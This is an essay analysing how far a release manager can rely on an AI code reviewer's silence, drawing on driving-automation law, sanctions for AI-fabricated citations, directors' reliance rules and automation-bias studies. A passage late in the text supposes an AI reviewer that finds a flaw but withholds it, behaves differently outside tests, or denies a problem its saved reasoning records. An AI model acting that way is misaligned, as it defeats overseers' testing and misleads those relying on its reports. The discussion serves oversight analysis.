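It is easier to excuse the mistaken disclosure of a privileged letter than a data leak. If a court refuses the excuse, the main consequence is that the opponent can use the letter, and a party that notices the mistake quickly can often get it back. The release manager can't recall customers' data in the same way. Rule 502(b) therefore supports her argument that screening software can be part of reasonable care, but it doesn't show how much care is enough when the harm is irreversible.

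### When may a driver stop watching?

Laws on self-driving cars have to address what a person should do when the machine in control gives no warning. The UK and Germany both let a driver turn to something else while the car drives itself, but their rules differ on what happens if the car fails to alert the driver that help is needed.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is someone who sits where she could take control while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. During that time, she has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. If she needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand", which gives her a set period to do so. She loses the immunity when she takes control or when that period runs out. She must still be fit to drive and meet duties unrelated to steering, such as having insurance.

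Section 1b of the German Road Traffic Act allows a driver using an automated driving system to turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls, but she must remain alert enough to take over. She must take over without delay when the system prompts her to, or when she recognises, or obvious circumstances should make her recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

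| | UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Germany, Road Traffic Act, section 1b |
|---|---|---|
| May she look away? | Yes, while an authorised feature is driving | Yes, but she must stay alert enough to take over |
| When must she take over? | After a transition demand | After a request, or when obvious circumstances show that the system is no longer fit for use |
| If the car gives no warning | She keeps her immunity from driving offences | She may be at fault if the need was obvious |
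| In force? | Passed in May 2024; the government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027 | Since June 2017 |

Suppose a car's software does not recognise that the car has entered roadworks. The woman behind the wheel is answering emails. Other drivers are sounding their horns and workers are waving at her, but the car issues no demand that she take over. If it then hits a barrier, the British rule would protect her from prosecution for careless driving, while a German court could find that she should have looked up.

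The German rule is more intuitive, and it resembles how the law on human experts treats red flags. It also makes some use of the driver's presence in the car. But it puts her in a difficult position, because the law allows her to look away and she may later have to defend what she failed to notice. "Obvious" has to mean obvious to someone who was legitimately answering emails, or the permission would mean very little. Hindsight adds to the difficulty, because a judge who has watched the recording knows exactly when she should have looked up.

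The British rule avoids that problem and encourages manufacturers to build cars that don't depend on people noticing things. But it may sometimes protect a person who saw the danger and did nothing. That is acceptable only if the car rarely fails to issue a demand when it should, so the Act relies mostly on its requirements for authorisation. A feature must be able to drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. Its demands must be perceptible and leave enough time to respond, and the car must be able to cope safely if the user doesn't take over.

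No public authority has certified that the release manager's AI reviewer is safe to use without a human reading the code, and nobody has defined the warning that would end her right to rely on it. The German approach is therefore a better model for her. Under it, she could rely on the reviewer for ordinary changes but would have to act on any obvious problem, such as a change that switches off password checks.

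German law also helps a driver prove that her car never warned her. Section 63a of the same Act requires such cars to record when control passes between the driver and the system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when it develops a fault. Dealers Auto had no comparable record for its software.

### The safety driver in the Uber crash

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It gave Vasquez no warning until about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

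Vasquez could not reasonably have treated the car's silence as a sign that the road was clear. Her job was to watch the road and intervene. According to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber had not designed the system to alert the operator when the car needed emergency braking. The board concluded in 2019 that the immediate cause of the crash was that she failed to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone.

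It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and failing to deal with the complacency that automation produces. Uber had switched off the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car, to avoid conflicts with its own system. Prosecutors nevertheless found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

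Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury decided how far the automation excused her. The outcome is consistent with the idea that a person whose task is to watch a machine can't rely on it to signal when she should watch. The British immunity would not have helped her, because a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously under the Act only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. But the case is a poor precedent for punishing ordinary overseers, because Vasquez was looking away from a road she could have seen, while a release manager may study a change carefully and still miss the flaw.

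Her employer's instructions therefore matter a great deal. If the company tells the manager to read every change and treats the AI as an extra check, she is closer to Vasquez. If it tells her to read only what the AI flags, she is closer to the person answering emails in the car, though no statute protects her.

### Lawyers who did not check what the AI wrote

Courts have been much less forgiving of lawyers who file documents citing cases that an AI system invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers vouched for the cases when the court asked about them, and the judge sanctioned the lawyers for bad faith.

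In *Clinco v. Commissioner* (2026), Judge Holmes of the Tax Court warned that submitting a brief with fictitious cases "is a recipe for sanctions", according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Legal Hallucinations and Evidentiary Failures*. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) cites *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, as further evidence that courts can punish unverified AI falsehoods under existing rules. The main one is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. The lawyer remains responsible for the contents whichever tool produced the draft.

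Sanctions aren't automatic. Restrepo and colleagues note that courts have tended to impose them when the errors were numerous or serious, or when the lawyer gave evasive answers afterwards. In *United States v. Cohen*, the court declined to impose them because nobody had established bad faith. But a lawyer who says she didn't know AI could invent cases now has a weak excuse, because several professional bodies have issued guidance since 2024 telling lawyers to understand the technology's limitations before using it for clients.

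Restrepo and colleagues also argue that spot checks are dangerous, because an AI can produce a long run of accurate text before it invents something, and the accurate part makes the reader less careful. Their evidence for the mechanism is a deliberately simplified mathematical model of one component of a language model, so a lawyer can't use it to predict when a real system will fail. The advice to check every citation still makes sense, because a brief has a limited number of them and each is easy to look up.

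These rulings don't necessarily count against the release manager, although she also let an AI's mistake through without checking, because a false statement is easier to test than silence. An invented case has a name and a reference, so a lawyer can search for it and find that it doesn't exist. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes two and a half hours. A missed flaw in a program has no name or reference to search for, so the manager would have to redo the review to find it, which would take about 500 hours a month. In the negligence formula, the burden of checking is small for the lawyer and may be enormous for her.

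The lawyer also adopts the AI's statement and repeats it to a judge who relies on it. A manager who approves a change usually says only that it may go out. But if she signs a certificate that she has personally reviewed the code, she makes a statement of her own, which is false if she hasn't reviewed it, even if the AI raised no concerns.

A lawyer can rely on silence too. Suppose she asks an AI tool whether any recent decision undermines her argument, and it wrongly reports none. With no false citation to look up, she can discover the mistake only by searching another way. If she also searched an established legal database and it missed the decision too, she has made the kind of effort that helped Olsen. But she would have little excuse if the tool had failed to flag invented cases in a brief, because she could have looked them up herself.

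## Can reliance on an AI meet the conditions of disclosure, competence and reasonableness?

When Jiaxing Huang blamed TurboTax for her missing form, the judge did not decide whether a program could be the competent professional that the tax rules require. Company lawyers have debated a similar question about advice to directors, and it is already a practical one. Thompson Coburn's *Directors’ Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026) cites a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, in which 82% said they had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months.

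The release manager isn't a director, so the statutes that protect directors don't cover her. But a court deciding whether she took reasonable care would probably ask much the same questions about the AI reviewer as about a human adviser.

### Must the adviser be a person?

In his May 2026 lecture, Bell gave two reasons to doubt that section 189, the Australian rule on directors' reliance, covers an AI system. The rule protects a director who relies on an expert, and in his view the expert "must be a person" who gave or prepared the advice. The director must also assess the advice independently, and Bell asked how she could do that when nobody knows, or perhaps can know, what data the system used or how it reached its answer. He left the question open because he might have to decide it in court.

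The section's wording supports his view that a person is needed, but parliament could change it. Bell quotes the legal scholars Natania Locke and Helen Bird, who suggested in 2020 that the reliance provisions might become "unnecessarily restrictive" as machines produce more of the information and advice that directors use.

The threat of penalties like those imposed on Star's executives also gives directors some practical reason to trust a human adviser, but nobody can fine an AI system. Pinsent Masons reports that a draft statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which explains how existing English law applies to new technology, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. An amended section 189 would therefore work best if it made someone answerable for the system's advice, such as its developer or the company that chose it.

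Bell's point about opacity seems less decisive, because a director can't directly observe a lawyer's thinking either. The director could still apply the German plausibility check to an AI's written report, for example by looking for contradictions.

Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, is more sceptical. She argues that the Delaware statute and the German check both assume a human expert whom directors can challenge and whose explanations they can follow. With an AI "there is no conversation", she writes, even if language models give that impression. She also thinks AI systems fail differently from calculators or consultants, so directors can't simply carry over their habits from either. A manager can question an AI reviewer about its comments, and the answers may well expose a mistake. But they may not show how the AI reached its verdict, particularly as models do more of their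 reasoning without writing it down.

Silence makes an independent assessment even harder, because there is no text to check for contradictions. The release manager can only assess the process behind the silence, by finding out what the reviewer examined and how often it misses things. Section 189 requires an assessment of "the information or advice", so even if it were extended to cover AI advisers, it might not protect a director who relied only on silence.

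Delaware seems to leave more room. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera thinks that boards using AI to monitor their companies for misconduct and other risks may still rely on officers, experts or vendors under section 141(e), as long as the reliance is informed and they reassess it periodically. Directors don't have to understand machine learning, but they should know where the company uses the system, put a manager in charge of it and review its performance. The directors are then relying on the people who supply and run the AI, and Matera doesn't say that the system itself is the expert. The statute also protects reliance on the company's records, so a director might get closer to protection for relying on the system itself by pointing out that an AI reviewer's log is such a record.

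However, Matera is writing about a lenient standard. Under Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine, directors who fail to oversee their company are liable only if they acted in bad faith. In a longer post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that a board can't consciously disregard a warning that never appears. That is a good defense against an accusation of bad faith, but not against one of negligence, which can rest on failing to look for a warning when a careful person would have.

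South African law may offer another route. The business judgment rule discourages courts from second-guessing honest and informed business decisions, and Nyasulu and Olivier (2025) think it can excuse directors who use AI if they assess and monitor it properly. Bell doubts that the Australian version would protect a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation, because it covers only conscious judgments. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who relied on silence, since a manager who lets 933 unflagged changes through in a month can hardly have made a conscious judgment about each. But an executive who studied the reviewer's test results and decided that staff need read only flagged changes did make a conscious judgment about when to rely on the reviewer.

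### What *Bekier* allows

*ASIC v Bekier*, the Star casino case, was the first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI. The directors had complained about the volume of their board papers, some of which arrived minutes before a meeting. Justice Lee found "nothing objectionable" in using AI tools to help with such material, according to the Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026). *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) quotes his condition that any use should be "controlled and transparent". He advised boards to adopt formal policies instead of tolerating private use. These remarks did not affect the result, as Shadow AI Watch (2026) notes, so they don't bind later courts.

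Lee also warned that AI summaries are no substitute for reading the papers carefully. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) discusses what happens if a summary omits an important issue, a case of relying on an AI's silence. The firm concludes that a director who depends solely on AI to find the issues in her papers faces a significant risk of liability. That follows from the Centro case, where the judge treated approving the accounts as the board's own job. The same reasoning would apply to a release manager whose job is to read every change.

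Montagnani and Passador argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (2026) that courts should defer to directors only where AI tools "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment". When an AI reviewer doesn't flag a change, it substitutes for the manager's judgment. On this view, someone has to exercise judgment earlier, when deciding which changes the tool can clear. Montagnani and Passador also worry that companies will produce records of oversight without doing much overseeing, so a signed policy doesn't prove that anyone thought about it.

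Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, is more enthusiastic about AI than Bell. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, warns against "illogically holding AI to a different standard" when we already accept that people make mistakes. But he also insists that lawyers check everything an AI produces before they use it. These positions are consistent for a legal brief, since a careful lawyer would check a junior colleague's draft too. They are hard to combine when the AI has produced nothing, because the only way to check its silence is to repeat the review. Vos predicts that a judge faced with 1,000 machine-made decisions will end up approving them under time pressure.

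A director who can't use section 189 loses a presumption in her favour, but the court still has to decide whether she took reasonable care. The release manager starts in the same position, without the presumption.

### When a human adviser uses AI

The simplest way to meet the requirement that the overseer rely on a person is to put a human expert between the AI and the overseer. Bell accepts that an expert may use AI in preparing advice, but adds that the director may then need reasonable grounds to believe that the expert is competent in using AI responsibly, as well as in the expert's own field.

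Delegation is more awkward because Australian directors can delegate their powers to any person, but not to an AI system. Bell asks whether a delegate who simply has an AI do the work has in effect passed the power to the AI. He suggests that boards require managers to say whether they used AI in a report, what they did to verify the results and whether they consider them reliable.

Suppose the release manager's security consultant runs the AI reviewer on each change and then emails her that the change is safe. If he also reads the unflagged changes and catches half the remaining defects, the residual risk falls from 0.21% to about 0.11%. If he only forwards the result, the risk stays at 0.21%. His emails may look the same in both cases, so she should ask what he did. If his answer later turned out to be untrue, it would help excuse her. A rule that protected her whenever a human name appeared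 on the email would encourage companies to hire people to forward results.

### What did the AI receive?

People who consult a human expert usually tell him the facts themselves. With an automatic reviewer, whoever set it up has already decided most of what it receives, including how much of the surrounding code it can read, and which problems it should look for. The manager may never have seen those settings. If they excluded the relevant file, she is like a director whose staff sent the lawyer an incomplete set of documents. It seems fair to hold the omission against her only if she knew about it or could easily have discovered it. Her employer cannot use the same defence, because it chose the settings.

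Sometimes only the manager knows a relevant fact, such as the outside contractor's access to the server in the earlier example. A good consultant would ask who could reach the server, but an automatic reviewer will often comment only on the code it is given. The manager may therefore have to volunteer more to an AI than she would to a person, for example by describing the contractor's access in the notes with the change. If she knew about the contractor and didn't mention it, the reviewer's silence does not excuse her, however low its miss rate.

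But she shouldn't give the reviewer everything, because all eight models in Kumar's tests found fewer problems when they received more context. The German court's requirement of a full account and the "necessary" documents is a better guide than assuming that more disclosure is always safer.

The wording of a request also affects what an AI will object to. Bell describes the case of Krafton, a South Korean games publisher that faced a payment of up to $250 million over its purchase of a studio. Its chief executive wanted to avoid paying, but Krafton's lawyers warned him that dismissing the studio's key employees would not settle whether the money was due and could lead to a lawsuit. He turned to ChatGPT and followed almost all of its recommendations. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that Krafton had broken the agreement. A person who asks an AI how to carry out a plan can't infer much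 if it doesn't object to the plan.

The chief executive deleted his chat logs, but the AI's answers still became evidence against him. If a manager asked a fair question and supplied the relevant facts, the same kind of log would be her best proof of disclosure.

### Has anyone tested it?

A company can judge a consultant by qualifications and past work. These are imperfect guides, but someone who has secured banking software for ten years can probably secure a hospital's software too. An AI's skill carries over less predictably from one task to another. The systems described earlier caught from 8% to 96% of the problems in different tests. Locke and Bird, in *Revving up AI and directors’ duties*, conclude that companies must regularly monitor and test these systems and cannot assume they are accurate. The law firm Goodwin (2026) likewise advises directors that relying on an AI's untested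 output is no substitute for their own judgment.

In one respect, an AI can meet the competence condition better than a human expert, because it is easier to test. A company can have an AI reviewer check 100 changes with planted flaws overnight, while few consultants would agree to such a test before each contract. If the reviewer catches 90 of the 100, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 83% to 94%. With the manager's figures, that puts the residual risk between 0.12% and 0.37%, a more precise estimate than she could get from a consultant's CV.

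However, the test has to match the work. Suppose that ten of the 100 planted flaws involve encryption, and the reviewer misses five of those and five of the other 90. It scores 90% overall but only 50% on encryption. A manager who relies on the overall score when approving a change to the encryption code has a much weaker excuse than she thinks. The test also has to match the version in use, because a developer can replace the model behind a reviewer between one release and the next, whereas a consultant's abilities change slowly.

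The manager can form a reasonable belief about the tool's competence by asking the people responsible, without running the test herself. If the security department told her that it had tested this version for this purpose, she relied on colleagues whose job was to know. If nobody had tested it, she had only the developer's advertising and her own experience of the tool making sensible comments. She may have been honest, but she could have found out how little anyone knew by emailing to ask what the tool tends to miss.

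### Is the reviewer independent?

An AI is obviously a poor choice to review code it wrote itself, but it could pass the German test of independence because nobody has told it what to conclude.

The ISION case involved a similar overlap. According to Langenbucher, a member of the supervisory board had suggested the strategy that courts later declared illegal, and his law firm then worked on the share issue. A director who asked that firm whether the strategy was lawful would have come close to asking the person who suggested it. However, the court rejected the executives' defence mainly because investigating the law was part of their own duty.

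When the same AI model writes and reviews code, the misunderstanding behind a flaw may also prevent the model from noticing it. Suppose the model wrote all 20 of the month's defective changes, and half of the defects come from misunderstandings that also affect its reviews. It misses all ten of those and one of the other ten. That leaves 11 defects among 942 silent changes, a residual risk of 1.2% instead of 0.21%. The true share could be much lower or higher than half, so a company has to measure the miss rate on code that the model wrote. Using another developer's model may help, but the two models could have learned the same mistakes.

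In Locke and Bird's account, the legal scholars John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller argue that automated systems reduce the problem of self-interested managers because an AI has no career to protect or bonus to earn. Locke and Bird reply that the systems may partly serve their developers' aims. For example, a developer that sells both a coding assistant and a reviewer has a commercial reason to limit how often the reviewer criticizes the assistant's code.

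AI also makes it easier to shop for a favourable opinion. Suppose an AI reviewer catches a particular flaw in 90% of runs and the runs are independent. A manager who reruns it until it reports no flaw, up to five times, has a 41% chance of getting a clean result. This may take her a few minutes, whereas asking five consultants would mean paying five fees. If the reviewer gives the same answer every time, rerunning it won't help her. Either way, the company should keep the logs of every run, because they would show that she had seen the warning and tried again.

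### Does being deceived make a better excuse?

The manager seems to have an especially strong excuse if the AI found the flaw but left it out of its report. Star's non-executive directors were in a comparable position, because executives kept serious risks from them. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that these directors avoided liability even though some of the relevant information was in the board papers, sometimes buried in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports.

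But the manager sees no comment from the AI whether it missed the flaw or withheld it, so her evidence at the time is the same. If approving the change was careless in one case, it was equally careless in the other. Learning afterwards that the AI had found the flaw may change our view of the AI, or of the company that built it, without improving our view of her.

Bell cites the English case *Madoff Securities v Raven*, where the judge said that directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague "bamboozle" them into giving up their responsibilities altogether. Bell thinks AI, with its apparent self-confidence, can bamboozle people too. An overseer who had stopped exercising any judgment can't claim that deception prevented her from doing so.

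Deception strengthens an overseer's excuse when it defeats a precaution she took. Suppose the company tested the AI reviewer with planted flaws and it caught 90%, but it behaves differently outside tests and catches only 60% of real ones. She believed, with good reason, that the residual risk was 0.21% when it was 0.85%. Or suppose she asked the reviewer whether it had noticed any security problem, and it answered no although its saved reasoning described one. In both cases she did what a careful person would do, and the AI's behaviour made the results misleading. Deception does not strengthen the excuse of an overseer who ran no tests and asked no questions, because she took no precaution that it could defeat.

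This excuse will probably weaken over time. Research on models that recognise tests or leave things out of their reasoning is already public, and a company that knows about it should allow for a higher miss rate in use than in testing. A release manager could still reasonably be unaware of that research, but the people who choose her tools have less excuse.

### Warning signs about the reviewer

A red flag is usually a fact about the matter being reviewed, such as a change that switches off password checks. Matera also describes "second-order red flags", which suggest that the monitoring system itself has stopped working properly. His examples include declining performance and a mismatch between the system's reports and the findings of regulators or whistleblowers. The auction house missed such a warning when it failed to notice that its software was generating far fewer forms.

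Matera also lists unexplained stability in the number of alerts, which is easier to overlook. In a normal month the manager's reviewer flags 67 changes, 18 of them defective and 49 sound. If a rushed quarter raises the number of defective changes from 20 to 100, a reviewer that still catches 90% of them should flag about 135 changes. If it still flagged only 67, it would be missing far more defects than before, even though the steady count would look reassuring. The manager can notice this only if she knows that the work has become more error-prone, as people who supervise a rushed quarter usually do.

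Once she has seen such a sign, whether her reliance is reasonable depends on how she responds. She might report the sign and read more of the changes herself until someone explains it. If she reports it and her employer tells her to carry on, she has a good excuse against her employer but a weaker one against customers, since she knew the AI's silence had become less reliable.

### Was another check worth its cost?

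Even without red flags, a careful person may look again if a second look is cheap and the possible harm is serious. Suppose a human check costs $60 and catches half of the defects that the AI missed. The negligence formula compares that cost with the loss that the check can be expected to prevent:

expected loss prevented = r × c × L

where r is the residual risk after the AI's silence, c is the share of remaining defects that the check catches and L is the average loss from a defect that gets through. With a residual risk of 0.21% and a loss of $100,000, the check prevents an expected loss of $107, so it is worth $60. With a loss of $20,000 it prevents only $21, so it isn't. The table adds the reviewer that catches 60% of defects and a reviewer that never saw the relevant file.

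| Residual risk after silence | Saved if a defect costs $20,000 | Saved if a defect costs $100,000 | Loss above which a $60 check is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (AI catches 90%) | $21 | $107 | $56,000 |
| 0.85% (AI catches 60%) | $85 | $426 | $14,100 |
| 2% (AI never saw the file) | $200 | $1,000 | $6,000 |

For a $20,000 loss, the same decision by the manager to skip the check is therefore reasonable with the better reviewer but careless with the worse one.

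She may not know which reviewer she has. If she thinks the two equally likely, a check on a $20,000 defect prevents about $53 of losses on average, slightly less than it costs, and skipping it looks defensible. But if the reviewer catches only 60%, checking all 939 silent changes would cost about $56,300 and prevent $80,000 of losses, a net gain of $23,700 a month. A test that settled the question would be worth up to half of that, about $11,800, for each month the company could use the result. A company that never tested its reviewer therefore can't easily defend itself by saying it didn't know the miss rate.

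The manager also can't check everything. At half an hour each, 933 checks would take about 467 hours a month. If she has 40 hours to spare, she can do 80. Those 80 checks would catch 0.8 defects on average if she checked changes in folders that the AI never examined, where the risk is 2%, but fewer than 0.1 if she checked changes that the better reviewer had examined. Her choice of what to check may therefore be better evidence of her care than the number of checks she did.

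She can't rely on the company-wide average loss when she knows that a change is unusually dangerous. An average of $20,000 per defect might mean that one defect in 100 causes a $2 million leak and the others do no damage. If a change affects the customer database, where one defect in ten causes such a leak, the average loss per defect is $200,000. A check then prevents an expected loss of $214, even with the better reviewer.

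The formula also counts losses regardless of who suffers them. Suppose a defect costs the company $20,000 and its customers $80,000. A company that counts only its own loss expects each check to save $21, which is less than the check costs, so it tells the manager to skip it. When everyone's losses are counted, the expected saving is $107, which is more than the check costs, so skipping it is careless. Negligence law counts foreseeable harm to other people, so an instruction that is profitable for the company can still be negligent.

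Even when skipping checks is efficient overall, the benefits and losses may fall on different people. Suppose the company uses the better reviewer, and each defect costs customers $20,000 and the company nothing. Skipping all 933 checks saves the company about $56,000 a month and lets through one extra defect. The savings exceed the loss, but the customers receive none of them and never agreed to the arrangement. The manager could reasonably say that she wasn't careless, but the customers could reasonably reply that this doesn't explain why they should bear the loss.

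The least certain number in the calculation may be the share of remaining defects that a human check would catch. Half is a guess, and a person who knows that the AI found nothing may read less attentively. If she would catch only a tenth of what remained, checking for a $100,000 defect would prevent an expected loss of $21 instead of $107, and the check would no longer be worth $60.

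## How often do people miss what the AI misses, and how are they judged?

The value of a human check depends on how carefully a person still looks once she knows that the AI found nothing. Researchers began measuring this in flight simulators in the 1990s. The best recent evidence comes from radiology, where later tests show which scans contained a disease that the AI missed.

### Acting on alarms and relaxing without them

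Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways of responding to a warning system, compliance and reliance. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. The release manager complies when she holds back a flagged change and relies when she lets an unflagged one through with little or no reading.

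A manager can respond well to the AI's flags and still handle unflagged changes badly. If she investigates every flag, she looks conscientious to her colleagues, but that is no evidence of how she treats the changes without flags. She also gets better feedback on how she responds to flags, because when she investigates a false alarm she usually learns that it was false, whereas a missed defect may never come to light. People learn imperfectly even from errors they can see. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, students partly adjusted to how good a warning was but kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment.

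Meyer and colleagues found that the two habits are separate but related, and that the rate of false alarms affects both. A company that makes its AI reviewer raise fewer false alarms may therefore also change how carefully people read what the reviewer doesn't flag.

Relaxing when there is no alarm can be sensible. With the reviewer that catches 90% of defects, silence lowers the risk from 2% to 0.21%, so the manager can reasonably spend less time on an unflagged change than on an unchecked one. Relaxing becomes a bias when she does it more than the evidence warrants. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 paper on AI that helps doctors make decisions, proposes the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence of safety, whether or not one knows how often the system misses things. The paper argues that this gets more dangerous as people trust the system more.

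### Students and pilots

The classic experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The other half had only their instruments and did better at the monitoring task.

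*Automation*, a report from this line of research, explains why the aid itself caused the omission errors, in which people missed a problem because the aid hadn't pointed it out. People with and without the aid faced the same events, so general inattentiveness would have affected both groups. But the aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. A tool can therefore improve its users' average performance while making them more likely to overlook the problems it misses.

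Students in a simulator have little at stake, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with highly automated cockpits. Telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and careful people may simply feel more accountable, so this is only weak evidence that threatening overseers with blame makes them check more.

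The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. This matters when judging an overseer afterwards, because a release manager who testifies that she opened the file and saw nothing wrong may be honest but mistaken about what she looked at.

### Ten experienced readers and the cancers that the AI missed

The closest recent test of reliance on an AI's silence comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose mammograms on which the tool was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something in 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

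When readers used the AI, the median share they caught of the 14 cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%. A typical reader therefore missed about four of these cancers alone and eight or nine with the AI. On healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39%, up from 21% without it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports the researchers' suggestion that developers concentrate on reducing misses, since human readers may dismiss false alarms.

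Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers searched slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer, fixing their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. Such a small change probably doesn't fully explain a doubling of missed cancers. Readers may also have seen something odd and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

One weakness of the study is that everyone read the mammograms without AI first. If readers had become more reluctant to call women back the second time, that alone would have made them miss more cancers and clear more healthy cases. The eye-tracking is some evidence against this, because *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' visual search changed only where the AI was wrong. The readers also had little experience of working with AI. The researchers treated the study as a pilot, and 39% is too uncertain to use as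 a general estimate of how many AI misses people catch.

Experience seems to protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans in which the AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these cases unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times. This makes sense because an expert can examine the spot the AI marked and use her skill to reject it, but when the AI misses something, she has no marked spot to examine.

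A well-known earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues mixed the two kinds of error. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These effects are large, but every mammogram came with a suggestion, so they show more about how people respond to bad advice than to silence.

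People don't always defer to machines, though. Some screening programmes have two readers examine each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers who received a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. These readers had to give their own opinion on every case. A release manager whose employer expects her to concentrate on flagged changes probably has different habits.

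### What the 45.5% figure means

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act anticipates automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, but cannot prevent it. It cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament on knee scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. That figure is a share of the clinicians' errors, so it doesn't show how often overseers miss what an AI misses.

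Each clinician read 200 scans with AI and the same 200 without it, at least two weeks apart and in random order, for a total of 8,000 pairs of readings. With the AI, they made 290 errors. In 132 of these (45.5% of the errors and 1.7% of all readings with the AI), the AI was wrong and the clinician gave the right answer without it. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who were right without it gave a wrong answer with it about 24% of the time, a rate inferred from the trial's breakdown. This rate is more useful than the other two percentages for judging an individual.

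Even that may be too high, since people who read a difficult scan twice sometimes change their answer by chance. In about 60 readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one although the AI was wrong, and the AI's advice is unlikely to have caused those changes. A similar number of the 132 changes from right to wrong may also have been due to chance.

The published results don't divide the 132 errors into omissions (torn ligaments that the clinicians missed) and false alarms. The AI also displayed a diagnosis and a confidence level for every scan, so when it missed a tear, it gave a wrong answer, like the all-clear Copilot gave at Snowflake, rather than staying silent. The 45.5% therefore doesn't measure how often people miss a problem because a tool made no comment.

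The trial shows why a company might accept such errors. The AI corrected 833 mistakes, more than six times the 132 it seems to have caused, and raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. A hospital that removed the AI because of those 132 errors would harm more patients than it helped. But that overall benefit doesn't help a patient whose doctor would have been right without the AI.

The study also shows how hard it is to notice this bias in oneself. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI completely, especially when its confidence was low. The AI still misled each specialist 1.6 times on average, and each non-specialist 4.5 times. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and none thought the AI had misled them.

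### Is a common mistake excusable?

Suppose the release manager could show that most careful people would also have missed the flaw. If they would have missed it even without the AI, she has a strong defence, because her reliance on the AI made no difference. Her defence is weaker if they would have missed it only because the AI's silence made them relax, since common behaviour can still be careless. For example, a court would not call it careful driving to look at a phone, even though most drivers sometimes do it.

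But the second argument has some merit. Driving without a phone is easy, while staying fully alert for a rare problem, month after month, may be beyond most people. If training, warnings and 14 years' experience don't remove the effect, it is unfair to blame one person for failing to overcome it by willpower. We can fairly expect her to take the care that a conscientious person would manage with the same tool and workload.

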